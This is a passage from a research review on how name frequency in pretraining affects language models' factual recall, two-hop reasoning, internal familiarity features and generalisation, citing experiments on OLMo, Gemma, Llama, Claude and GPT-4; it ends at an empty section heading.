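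France appears 212 million times in the OLMo 2 corpus and has an area of about 552,000 km², while Brazil appears 67 million times and has an area of about 8.5 million km². The base-10 log ratio of France to Brazil is 0.50 for mentions and −1.19 for area, where a positive value favours France. A model that follows frequency picks France whichever country comes first, and one that follows area always picks Brazil. A model that follows position changes its answer when the order changes.

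To find out which term mattered most at each stage, the researchers removed one term at a time and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices. If the regression predicted 90% of the choices with all three terms but only 75% without mention frequency, that term would score 15 points.

Frequency scored highest early in training, followed by position and finally area. The early frequency phase hardly depended on the share of task sentences. It peaked around step 200 and faded by step 1,000, out of about 7,600. What came afterwards depended heavily on that share:

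| Task sentences in the training text | What the model followed after the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| 0% | Position, until training ended |
| 0.01% | Position, until training ended |
| 0.1% | Position, then area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Area, within the first 1,000 steps |

At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, 0.01% is about 5,000 task sentences, far fewer than the 23,220 pairs of countries. At 1% there are about 500,000, or more than 20 per pair on average, which is enough for a model to memorise answers. Chan and colleagues therefore trained another model without any task sentences for a fifth of the pairs. Its choices on those pairs followed the true areas about as closely as its choices on the other pairs did.

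This rules out simple memorisation of pairs, but every country still appeared in other comparisons. The model could have learned a ranking from those without storing any areas. The final phase therefore shows that the model's choices match the true order, but not necessarily that it looks up two areas and compares them.

### Making countries equally frequent

In a second experiment, Chan and colleagues kept the share of task sentences at 0.1% and changed how often each country appeared. The most frequent country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least frequent one in the naturally uneven distribution, and 11 times as often in the most even version.

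When countries appeared about equally often in the natural text, the frequency phase became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when the countries also appeared evenly in the task sentences. In that version, the models also learned the correct answers earliest and followed them most closely. The results for comparing countries by GDP were similar.

The early preference for a name like France therefore comes from how often the name appears in training, not from another feature such as its spelling. But some of the weakening is automatic, because a model can't favour frequent names when all names are about equally frequent.

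The faster learning is more interesting, but it has other possible explanations. To even out the mentions, the researchers had to choose different passages, which changed the topics as well as the counts. They give the example of dropping text about United States politics and adding text about tropical fruit in Madagascar. The even version also contained more text about rare countries, which make up much of the test.

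With uneven text, the preference for frequent names shrank during training but never disappeared. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country. Missing knowledge doesn't easily explain this, because every such pair contains one more frequent and one less frequent country, whichever is the right answer. However, large countries tend to be mentioned more, so pairs in which the more frequent country is larger probably also differ more in area, which makes them easier. Still, the result suggests that the fame shortcut in finished models could begin as a leftover from early training.

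### The same order in larger models

Chan and colleagues applied the same regression to saved copies of four OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. These models were trained on the ordinary corpus without added task sentences. On the country question, the answers of all four followed frequency first and then position. Only the two largest models' answers later followed area, after about a trillion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 400 billion for the 32-billion-parameter one.

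These changes would not have been visible from accuracy alone. The smallest model got 67% of the country comparisons right after 5 billion tokens, 44% after 693 billion and 61% at the end. Its score fell because it changed shortcuts, not because it forgot how large countries are. It went from picking the more frequent name, which works better than chance, to always picking the same position, which is right about half the time.

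The 32-billion-parameter model also answered questions about people, films, universities and US states, bringing the total to nine tasks. Each task had one version that asked for the larger value and another that asked for the smaller. In the earliest saved copy of the model, name frequency was the strongest influence in 15 of these 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value. Choosing the more frequent name is usually wrong in those eight, so the model was probably not using partial knowledge of the answers.

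By the end of this stage of training, the same model chose the larger country in both orders for 78% of pairs and the smaller one in both orders for 9%. Its answer still depended on the order for the other 13%. It learned some of the remaining tasks less well.

The OLMo 2 evidence is observational, because nobody changed the frequency of names in its corpus and retrained the models. The phases appear in the order expected from the small experiments, which makes the same cause plausible. But the experiments don't show how much of the final 32-billion-parameter model's behaviour comes from uneven frequencies.

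### People who never appear in combined facts

Researchers can control more than frequency. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of sentence in which people appear. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer, city of work, friend and enemy. Each person's biography stated these facts one at a time and was written in five wordings.

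Half the people, the exposed group, also appeared in extra text. In the most important versions, this text combined two facts without naming the person who links them, called the bridge entity. For example, "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" leaves out the friend's name, Delia Crane. The unexposed half never appeared in such sentences, and all their friends and enemies were also unexposed.

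The researchers pretrained models with 124 million parameters, then fine-tuned them on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people. They tested the models on the remaining exposed people and on the unexposed group. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the versions. "Database style" means the text lists facts as labelled entries instead of sentences.

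| Extra text about the exposed group | Unexposed: one fact | Unexposed: two facts | Exposed: two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 1 | 1 |
| Single facts, database style | 97 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined facts, friend or enemy named, sentences | 89 | 2 | 2 |
| Combined facts, friend or enemy unnamed, sentences | 75 | 1 | 54 |
| Combined facts, friend or enemy unnamed, database style | 40 | 1 | 71 |
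| Combined facts, named and unnamed, both styles | 82 | 1 | 76 |

The 97% and 76% come from different training runs. In several runs, accuracy on single facts about the unexposed group was lower because biographies made up only 30% of the training text. A second model of about the same size, based on the Llama design, gives a clearer contrast. With unnamed combined facts in database style, it correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions and 1% of two-hop questions about unexposed people, compared with 77% of two-hop questions about exposed people.

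The exposed group appeared in more text, but repetition alone does not explain the difference. Exposed people were also mentioned more often when the extra text repeated single facts or named the friend, and neither helped with two-hop questions, so the kind of exposure mattered. Naming the friend probably did not help because a sentence such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" lets the model predict Ashford directly from Delia's name. The model gets no practice in going from Marcus to Ashford without seeing her name.

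It is less certain that the models combined facts, even for exposed people. The test questions about these people had not appeared in fine-tuning, but the pretraining text included combined facts about them. A model that had stored the sentence about Marcus's friend could answer without using Delia's birthplace.

Two further results fit this explanation. In the run that reached 76%, the models answered only 60% of two-hop questions correctly when they got both single facts right. If they had been combining the facts, knowing both should have raised accuracy. They also answered only about 1% of three-hop questions about exposed people correctly. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the extra text teaches associations tied to particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts. Stored answers alone could then produce an accuracy gap.

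### Which of the two facts needs practice

An older experiment better separates combining facts from remembering combinations seen in training. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used symbols in place of names. The training data included 20 facts about each of 2,000 entities, with every fact stated individually. For 95% of the facts, it also included some two-hop combinations, while others were held out for the test. The remaining 5% of facts never appeared in a combination during training.

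After 14,000 steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly, but it correctly answered at most 9% of the new combinations of practised facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Since those combinations weren't in the training data, the model must have learned to combine facts. Yet it answered none of the combinations of unpractised facts, even after two million steps.

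Wang and colleagues got a different result with comparisons. They gave another model the values of 1,000 entities on 20 attributes, such as age, and trained it on comparisons based on 90% of these facts. After long training, it also correctly compared the remaining values, which had appeared only as single facts. This is better evidence of a general rule than the country experiment, because the model couldn't have learned those values from other comparisons.

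The proposed explanation is that a standard transformer passes a question through its stack of layers once. For a comparison, it can look up both values at the same time in the lower layers. For a two-hop question, it has to find the bridge entity that links the two facts first, then look up the second fact in a higher layer. Training favors storing a fact in the higher layers only if that fact has served as a second step.

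Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, confirmed that the second step is the obstacle. Their models eventually answered questions whose first fact had appeared only on its own in training, provided that the second had appeared in combinations. The models never succeeded when only the first fact had appeared in combinations. The researchers also removed certain facts from the second step of every training question, but kept them in the first step and as single facts. The models then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, and their performance on other questions didn't change.

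Partway through training, Ye and colleagues grouped facts by how often they had served as the second step in a chain. The models were more accurate on new questions whose second fact had been used this way more often. Counting all mentions of a fact would obscure this pattern, because it would combine statements of the fact alone with uses that complete a chain.

If large language models work similarly, the fame of the unnamed bridge entity should matter more than that of the entity in the question. Text often refers to famous people by their roles, as in a sentence about where the 44th president was born. This gives a model practice in using Obama's birthplace as a second step. Few sentences give it such practice with an obscure film director. A model might therefore do better on a question about the famous director of an obscure film than on one about the obscure director of a famous film.

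### Transfer without combined examples

A later result shows that Karmim and colleagues make too strong a claim when they call exposure to combined facts necessary for answering two-hop questions without written steps. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used the same symbolic task as Wang and colleagues, with 200 entities in the main version. They kept the standard transformer design and presented each individual fact a second time, with a placeholder that moved it to the position of the second step in a two-hop question. They added no combinations of the unpractised facts.

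The model eventually answered all the questions about unpractised facts. Further tests showed what this required:

| Change to the training data | Result on unpractised facts |
|---|---|
| Only the unpractised facts get the extra format | Fails |
| All practised facts but only some unpractised ones get it | Partly succeeds |
| All facts get it, but no two-hop examples appear | Fails, as it does on practised facts |

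The model thus needed two-hop examples to learn to combine facts, and a format shared by practised and unpractised facts to extend that skill. In a larger version with 2,000 entities, giving the format to only some unpractised facts did not help at all.

This makes it unlikely that transformers are incapable of such transfer. It is less clear how to apply the method to ordinary text. The symbolic questions always put each element in the same position, so a placeholder can line them up exactly, but sentences vary in length and order. Venuto and Venuto acknowledge that their format may not carry over. Another option is to change the model's design. Wang and colleagues found that sharing parameters between layers, so that higher layers can use facts stored for lower ones, improved performance on unpractised facts.

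### From small models to large ones

Recent models score far above 1% on two-hop questions in general, as described earlier, and these experiments don't imply that a large model will score that low when the questions are about obscure people. Karmim and colleagues tested larger models, up to 774 million parameters, but only without the extra text, so their results don't show how model size changes the benefit of exposure. Ye and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found broadly the same stages, although the results fluctuated much more.

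The division between exposed and unexposed people is also much sharper than in real text. A document about a local councillor may mention her party leader's home town in the next sentence, and a long document may contain both facts needed to answer a question. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether seeing facts close together can replace seeing them explicitly combined.

Ye and colleagues argue that their data resembles real text because most entities appear in richly connected contexts and only a few in isolation. This may be true of most mentions, but it is doubtful for most entities, since rare entities far outnumber common ones. The proportion matters because their models learned to use unpractised facts as first steps when 80% of facts were in the practised group, but not when 50% or 30% were.

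Written reasoning would probably remove much of the two-hop failure. In a run without extra text, Karmim and colleagues' model named the right friend 86% of the time and the right birthday 92%. If these successes were independent, a model that wrote down the friend's name first would correctly answer about 79% of questions about a friend's birthday, instead of 1%. These experiments are therefore better evidence about answers given without written reasoning than about the gap on CoLoTa, where every model wrote out its reasoning.

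### Whether balanced data would help

Chan and colleagues suggest that more even frequencies in pretraining text could make learning more efficient. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) gives some support for this when the goal is to store facts. Its method selects training text to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. A model with 110 million parameters, trained on the selected part of an annotated Wikipedia corpus, memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full corpus. But the gain depends partly on leaving facts out, and a model is unlikely to recall an obscure fact that has been removed from its training text.

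Uneven frequencies also have benefits. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and found a long plateau during which the models knew almost nothing about individuals. During this plateau, the models were developing the mechanism that connects a name with the facts about that person. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

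Showing some people more often than others shortened the plateau, because the mechanisms a model develops for the people it sees often also work for the rest. The person at rank r appeared in proportion to 1/r^α, where α = 0 gives everyone equal frequency. Values of α between 0.6 and 0.8 shortened the plateau most. At 0.7, the thousandth person appears about 1/126 as often as the first, compared with 1/1,000 under Zipf's law (α = 1). But after the plateau, uneven frequencies slowed learning about the rarest people.

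Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training first on a subset of people and then on everyone in equal proportions. This suggests that the best data distribution depends on whether a model still has to learn a general procedure or only needs to fill in facts.

*The Power of Power Law* (2026) provides further evidence against balancing the training data from the start. It treats each operation in a calculation such as 2 × 3 + 1 − 4 as a separate skill. Models trained on data in which some operations were much more common than others did better than models trained on all operations equally, even though the test used them equally. The advantage was larger when the models had to answer without writing out the steps.

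That seems to conflict with the country experiment, in which equal frequencies sped up learning. One possible reason is that the country models mainly had to learn the relative size of each country, while the arithmetic models had to learn how to chain operations. The tasks and training data differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Balancing real text would also discard a lot of data. Cutting mentions of China in the OLMo 2 corpus to the level of Luxembourg would remove about 98% of them, along with much other text in the same documents. Luxembourg is still far better known than a Taiwanese county councillor, so balancing would have to cut much more to help with rarely mentioned entities.

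### Whether extra text would help

Developers can instead write more text about rare entities. *Synthetic continued pretraining* finds that repeatedly rephrasing a small collection of documents soon brings little further benefit. The rephrased versions don't express the knowledge in enough different ways. Hao et al. (2026), in *Reformulation for Pretraining Data Augmentation*, report that rewriting documents more systematically eases the problems of repeating data, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. This general benefit doesn't show that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar entities gets smaller.

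When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, the models quickly lost much of their ability to recall facts about the original people, before learning much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly reduced this loss. Adding text about obscure entities during pretraining is therefore probably safer than adding it afterwards.

Karmim and colleagues' results suggest that extra text about some people won't help a model answer two-hop questions about others. Developers would have to write combined facts about every entity they wanted to cover, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of hops. Each invented person has 8 single facts, 16 two-hop facts and 32 three-hop facts, because only the friend and the enemy lead to another person. If each entity had 20 single facts that all led to other entities, as in Wang and colleagues'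 data, it would have 400 two-hop facts and 8,000 three-hop facts. Developers would need far less text to cover the same questions if they stated each single fact clearly and had the model write down the bridge entity before answering.

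## What happens inside the network

Researchers can also look for the causes of an accuracy gap in a model's intermediate computations. In several models, they have found signals that mark a name as familiar and affect whether the model answers. They have also traced how models chain two facts, but they apparently haven't traced how this differs between famous and rare entities.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the token's activation, and each layer updates it (Llama 3 8B has 32 layers). Within a layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Many properties of the text correspond to a direction in the activations, meaning a pattern of numbers that can be more or less strongly present. Researchers call a direction a feature when it has a recognisable meaning.

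A feature that is active for famous names and inactive for obscure ones may not affect the model's answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature's activation while the model is running and check whether the answer changes.

### Features that mark a name as known

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got none right. To find candidate features, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few features out of a large set. They scored each feature by

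share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it,

and reversed the subtraction to find features of unfamiliarity. They then picked the features whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so that a feature specific to athletes or songs would not qualify. The best ones were in the middle layers. One is active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

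When the researchers strengthened the unfamiliarity feature in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they changed the model so it couldn't produce this feature, it refused far fewer. Strengthening the familiarity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

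The features also affected recall. Some parts of the attention mechanism copy facts from the entity's name to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. They attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the unfamiliarity feature made them attend less to known ones too. A model that only weakly recognises a name might therefore fail to recall a fact it has stored, which could contribute to the recall failures found with WikiProfile. Nobody seems to have tested this. The natural effect may also be much smaller, because in the refusal tests the researchers added a vector about twice as large as the activation.

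### How a familiar name can trigger a false answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable substitute, with 30 million features, for the model's feed-forward networks and traced how these features influenced one another. They tested the results by changing the features in the original model.

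When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. The features behind this refusal seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the refusal features, and the model answered "basketball". The researchers then strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

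A model can recognise a name without having the fact needed to answer the question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

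Since CoLoTa and similar tests count refusals as errors, this mechanism could produce an accuracy gap without any difference in reasoning. A model that guesses only about famous entities will get some of those guesses right. The mechanism also makes false answers about famous people more likely than a refusal.

The evidence comes from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions had to be large compared with the natural activations. Strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, so the features they identified are evidently only part of the mechanism.

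### Familiar does not mean correct

The Karpathy error suggests that familiarity and correctness are separate signals. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12,293 factual prompts in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They blocked attention to the entity's name and measured how much the model's output changed. They classed a wrong answer as relying on the name if this changed the output more than it did for the average right answer. One such error is that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that text often mentions with him. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers in each category for the entities with the fewest and the most Wikipedia page views.

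| Page views | Right | Wrong, relying on the name | Wrong, not relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| Highest group | 52 | 14 | 34 |

Errors that relied on the name made up about 29% of all errors in the highest group and 1% in the lowest. For obscure entities, the model mostly gave answers that fitted the sentence but had little to do with the person named.

The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. A probe's score is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best probe for Llama 3 8B scored 0.93 on errors that did not rely on the name but only 0.69 on those that did. The corresponding scores for Mistral 7B were 0.92 and 0.63.

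Some of this contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, because they grouped together those that most resembled right answers. They acknowledge that this sorting partly determined the result for attention. They also disrupted the activations at the name and at the end of the prompt, which they had not used for sorting, and again found that right answers and errors that relied on the name were affected similarly.

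Training a model to refuse had the same limitation. After the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to refuse when its answer would not have relied on the name, it refused 82% of new cases of that kind, but only 28% of cases where it would have given a wrong answer that relied on the name. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and correctness in Polish Bielik models of four sizes. Brzezinka gave the models 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories, asked who or what each was, and checked the answers about athletes for correctness. The table shows how well a probe separated famous athletes from invented ones, and how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly in all five attempts.

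| Model size | Probe score | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

Probes could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly using even the smallest model's activations, although that model rarely described the famous people without an error. Small models often got the person right but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Probes separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones just as well, so the odd spelling of invented names can't explain their success. But very famous names are easy to tell from very obscure ones, so the test can't show whether larger models are better at recognising names of middling fame.

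Predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly was much harder. Where there were enough right and wrong answers to compare, probe scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern across models and grading rules. The sample of 42 athletes is too small to establish or rule out a signal of correctness. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B that predicted errors across several types of entity, but it scored only 0.73 on the same scale.

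Brzezinka did not intervene on the Bielik models, so the study doesn't show whether they use the familiarity signal. The models refused to answer only twice in 2,520 attempts, although most questions were about obscure or invented athletes. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused in all five attempts for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. A probe can therefore find a signal that hardly affects what the model does, and whether a model refuses probably depends on how its developers trained it.

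### Following two hops through the layers

An obscure entity could also cause errors after the model has recognised it, when the model must use one fact to find another. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied unfinished sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

Researchers read an activation by copying it into an unrelated prompt that makes the model name and describe an entity. In many cases, the lower-layer activation at the word "Imagine" made the model name John Lennon. Attention then carried information about him to the end of the sentence, mostly in the middle layers, and Yoko Ono appeared there in later layers. Blocking this transfer often changed the answer.

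The researchers compared questions the models answered correctly with questions the models got wrong despite getting both facts right separately. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity: right | Bridge entity: wrong | Answer: right | Answer: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
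| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

Biran and colleagues propose that a model fails when it identifies the bridge entity too late, because the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. The timings support this only in part. On average, the bridge entity appeared clearly later on failed questions in three of the six models, hardly later in Llama 2 7B, and slightly earlier in the other two. These averages exclude the many questions for which the method never found the bridge entity.

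An intervention gives better support. The researchers copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish the task. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position in the sentence. However, they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs, so some of the corrections could be due to chance.

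*Back Attention* (2025) is partly consistent with this account. In the 32-layer network it analyses, layers 7–20 store what the model knows about an entity, and layers 20–31 combine this with the relation in the question to find the next entity. On failed questions, information about the bridge entity reached the end of the sentence only around layer 28, too late for most of the layers that could find the answer to use it. The model then tended to answer with the bridge entity, which would mean answering "John Lennon" to the question about his wife.

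Zhang and colleagues examined why their small, eight-layer models could not use some facts as the second step of a two-hop question. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers learned only to output it, not to find it from a bridge entity. The researchers then trained just the upper layers on the same facts, presented as activations, with no two-hop examples. After this training, the models did much better on the two-hop questions they had failed.

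Lindsey and colleagues changed the bridge entity directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento. The answer must have depended at least partly on an internal step through the state, although they also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin.

The order of steps is less clear in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with up to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On Llama 3's four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the starting entity's name at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions. They conclude that the lower layers recall many related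 entities at once and the upper layers select among them. But an answer can be readable before the model uses it, and some answers may be easy to guess from the wording of the question.

### Whether rare entities take longer

If models identified rare bridge entities in later layers than famous ones, this could explain part of the accuracy gap on questions answered without written reasoning. No published study seems to have tested this. Biran and colleagues chose bridge entities with as many Wikidata statements as possible, so their results come from famous entities.

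*Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) compares popular and less popular subjects layer by layer. Rewording a question changed the retrieved information more when the subject was popular. However, the comparison covers only single facts and doesn't show when a model would find a bridge entity.

Zhang and colleagues found a more relevant hint in small models. They took a two-hop question and replaced the activation for its bridge entity with one for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the model answer incorrectly, so the model was representing one entity in several incompatible ways. Later, the model began to answer correctly after the replacement, first with activations from facts that had appeared in two-hop training questions and only afterwards with activations from facts that had not. Entities that seldom appear in combined facts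 might therefore keep inconsistent representations for longer. But this delay is in training steps, not layers, and the experiment did not vary how often entities appeared.

Researchers could match famous and obscure bridge entities and compare the layers at which they become readable, using only questions for which the model knows both facts. They could then copy activations from later layers back into earlier ones. If a larger share of failures on obscure entities than on famous ones occurs because the bridge entity becomes readable too late, this should correct a larger share of the obscure-entity failures.

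### Frequency and regular relations

There is direct evidence on frequency for a different property, how regularly a model represents a relation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* tests whether one simple formula can replace most of the model's computation for a relation, such as the instrument a musician plays:

activation for the answer ≈ W × activation for the name + b.

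The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. To test whether the formula describes what the model does, the researchers used it to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would say he played the guitar instead of the trumpet. They counted how often such changes worked and treated a success rate above 90% as nearly perfect.

Relations reached this level once their pairs of names appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. The researchers had copies of the OLMo models from different points in training, and in these models it didn't matter how early a relation passed the threshold.

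A model can represent a relation less regularly when its entities rarely appear together, yet still often answer questions about it correctly. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given five examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of the stars, although the changes based on the formula worked only 44% of the time.

The researchers intervened on the activations, but their evidence about frequency is correlational because they did not change the training text and retrain the models. Frequently mentioned relations may also be simpler in other ways. And because the thresholds are averages over whole relations, they don't show that a formula that works for Miles Davis fails for an obscure musician. A fairer test of the accuracy gap would compare common and rare names within one relation.

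The measurements may still help researchers estimate how familiar an entity is when a developer publishes a model but not its training text. A statistical model fitted to OLMo's activations estimated how often answers appeared in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases. When it used only the models' output probabilities and accuracy, that fell to 42%. It estimated 59 mentions of Caroline Bright, the actor Will Smith's mother, whose name appears 48 times. But it estimated almost a million mentions of the constellation Boötes, which appears 2,817 times.

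## What the results imply about generalisation

A model generalises when it handles cases that were not in its training data. A case may be new in its wording, its entities, its combination of facts or its underlying rule. Models often succeed with one kind of new case and fail with another, which partly explains why researchers disagree about whether models reason.

### Four kinds of new case

The question about whether Obama and Mitterrand could have met as presidents can change in each of these ways:

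| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | Did the two presidencies overlap? |
| Entities | Could Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi have met while both were council members? |
| Combination of known facts | Who was president of France in the year Obama was born? |
| Rule | Under a rule stated in the prompt, two terms overlap only if they share a leap year. Did these two? |

Several earlier results show that a model can have one of these abilities without the others. In WikiProfile, rewording a question made no significant difference, but asking about a less popular page did. The small models that Karmim and colleagues trained could state single facts about nearly everyone, but almost never combined two facts about people who had appeared only in single-fact text. New wording isn't always the easiest change for a model to handle. McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *Embers of Autoregression*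 (2023) that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, but only 17% when they were written in words with alternating capitals.

A good test therefore changes one thing at a time. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) trains models on logic problems written with 5,000 made-up words. It then tests them separately on problems with new vocabulary (other made-up words, or symbols such as X17) and on inferences longer or shorter than those in training.

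### Accuracy that depends on probability

McCoy and colleagues argue that training a model to predict text continues to affect everything else it does. They predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct output is as a piece of text and, to a lesser degree, how probable the input is. They expected this to hold even for tasks where a simple procedure gives the single right answer.

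One such task is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Other tasks showed similar contrasts:

| Common version | GPT-4 accuracy (%) | Rare version | GPT-4 accuracy (%) |
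|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76 | Join the second letters | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort them in reverse | 32 |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82 | Sort them in descending order | 80 |

The last row is a useful check because the two number orders appear about equally often in web text, and GPT-4 handled both about equally well.

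A model may not solve two questions in the same way even if a researcher considers them structurally identical. A person who knows how a shift cipher works can handle a shift of 2 by changing one number in the rule, but a model that has learned a separate letter table for each common shift would need a new table.

Accuracy also depended on the probability of the output. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on scrambled, improbable ones. Its mistakes were often fluent. For example, with a shift of 8, it decoded a sentence about there being another reason as "Say what you, think and then be silent".

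The probability of the input usually had little effect on accuracy, but recalling birthdays was a large exception. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. This is relevant to the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar entities, because a closed-book question about an obscure name also requires the model to recall facts from an improbable input. The final answer to a yes-or-no question is equally common whoever the question is about, although any steps the model writes out may have to include rare names and dates.

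McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable cases are harder for models, not that models can't solve them. Their experiments mostly used plain prompts without written reasoning.

### Why better computation should weaken the effect

The argument about outputs rests on Bayes' rule. Choosing the most probable output for a given input amounts to maximising

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate output fits the input, and the second how common that output is in general. If only one output fits, the second factor shouldn't matter. But a trained network rarely rules out every wrong output, so it may still produce a common one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave somewhat as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

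Suppose a common answer starts out favoured over a rare one by 9 to 1. If the evidence in the question favours the rare answer by 4 to 1, the common answer is still favoured by 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. If the evidence favours the rare answer by 20 to 1, the rare answer is more likely, by 20 to 9.

The strength of the evidence depends on how reliably the model computes. If a calculation picks the right one of two answers with probability r, its result favours the answer it picks by r to 1 − r. A reliability of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1, and about 95% gives 20 to 1. The rare answer starts to win once reliability passes 90%. Written reasoning could also help the rare answer win by adding checks, since two independent checks at 4 to 1 combine to give 16 to 1. The checks are rarely independent, though, because an early mistake carries over into later steps.

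Frequency effects should therefore shrink as models compute more reliably, and last longest on hard problems and very rare answers. If an answer's prior odds are 1 to 999, the computation must be more than 99.9% reliable for that answer to become the more likely one. More computation doesn't help if the model never stored the fact, because the evidence then favours neither answer and the common one keeps its full advantage.

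Favouring common answers can be sensible, as when choosing the more famous of two rivers, but it does harm when a test or user asks mainly about exceptions.

### Tests on reasoning models

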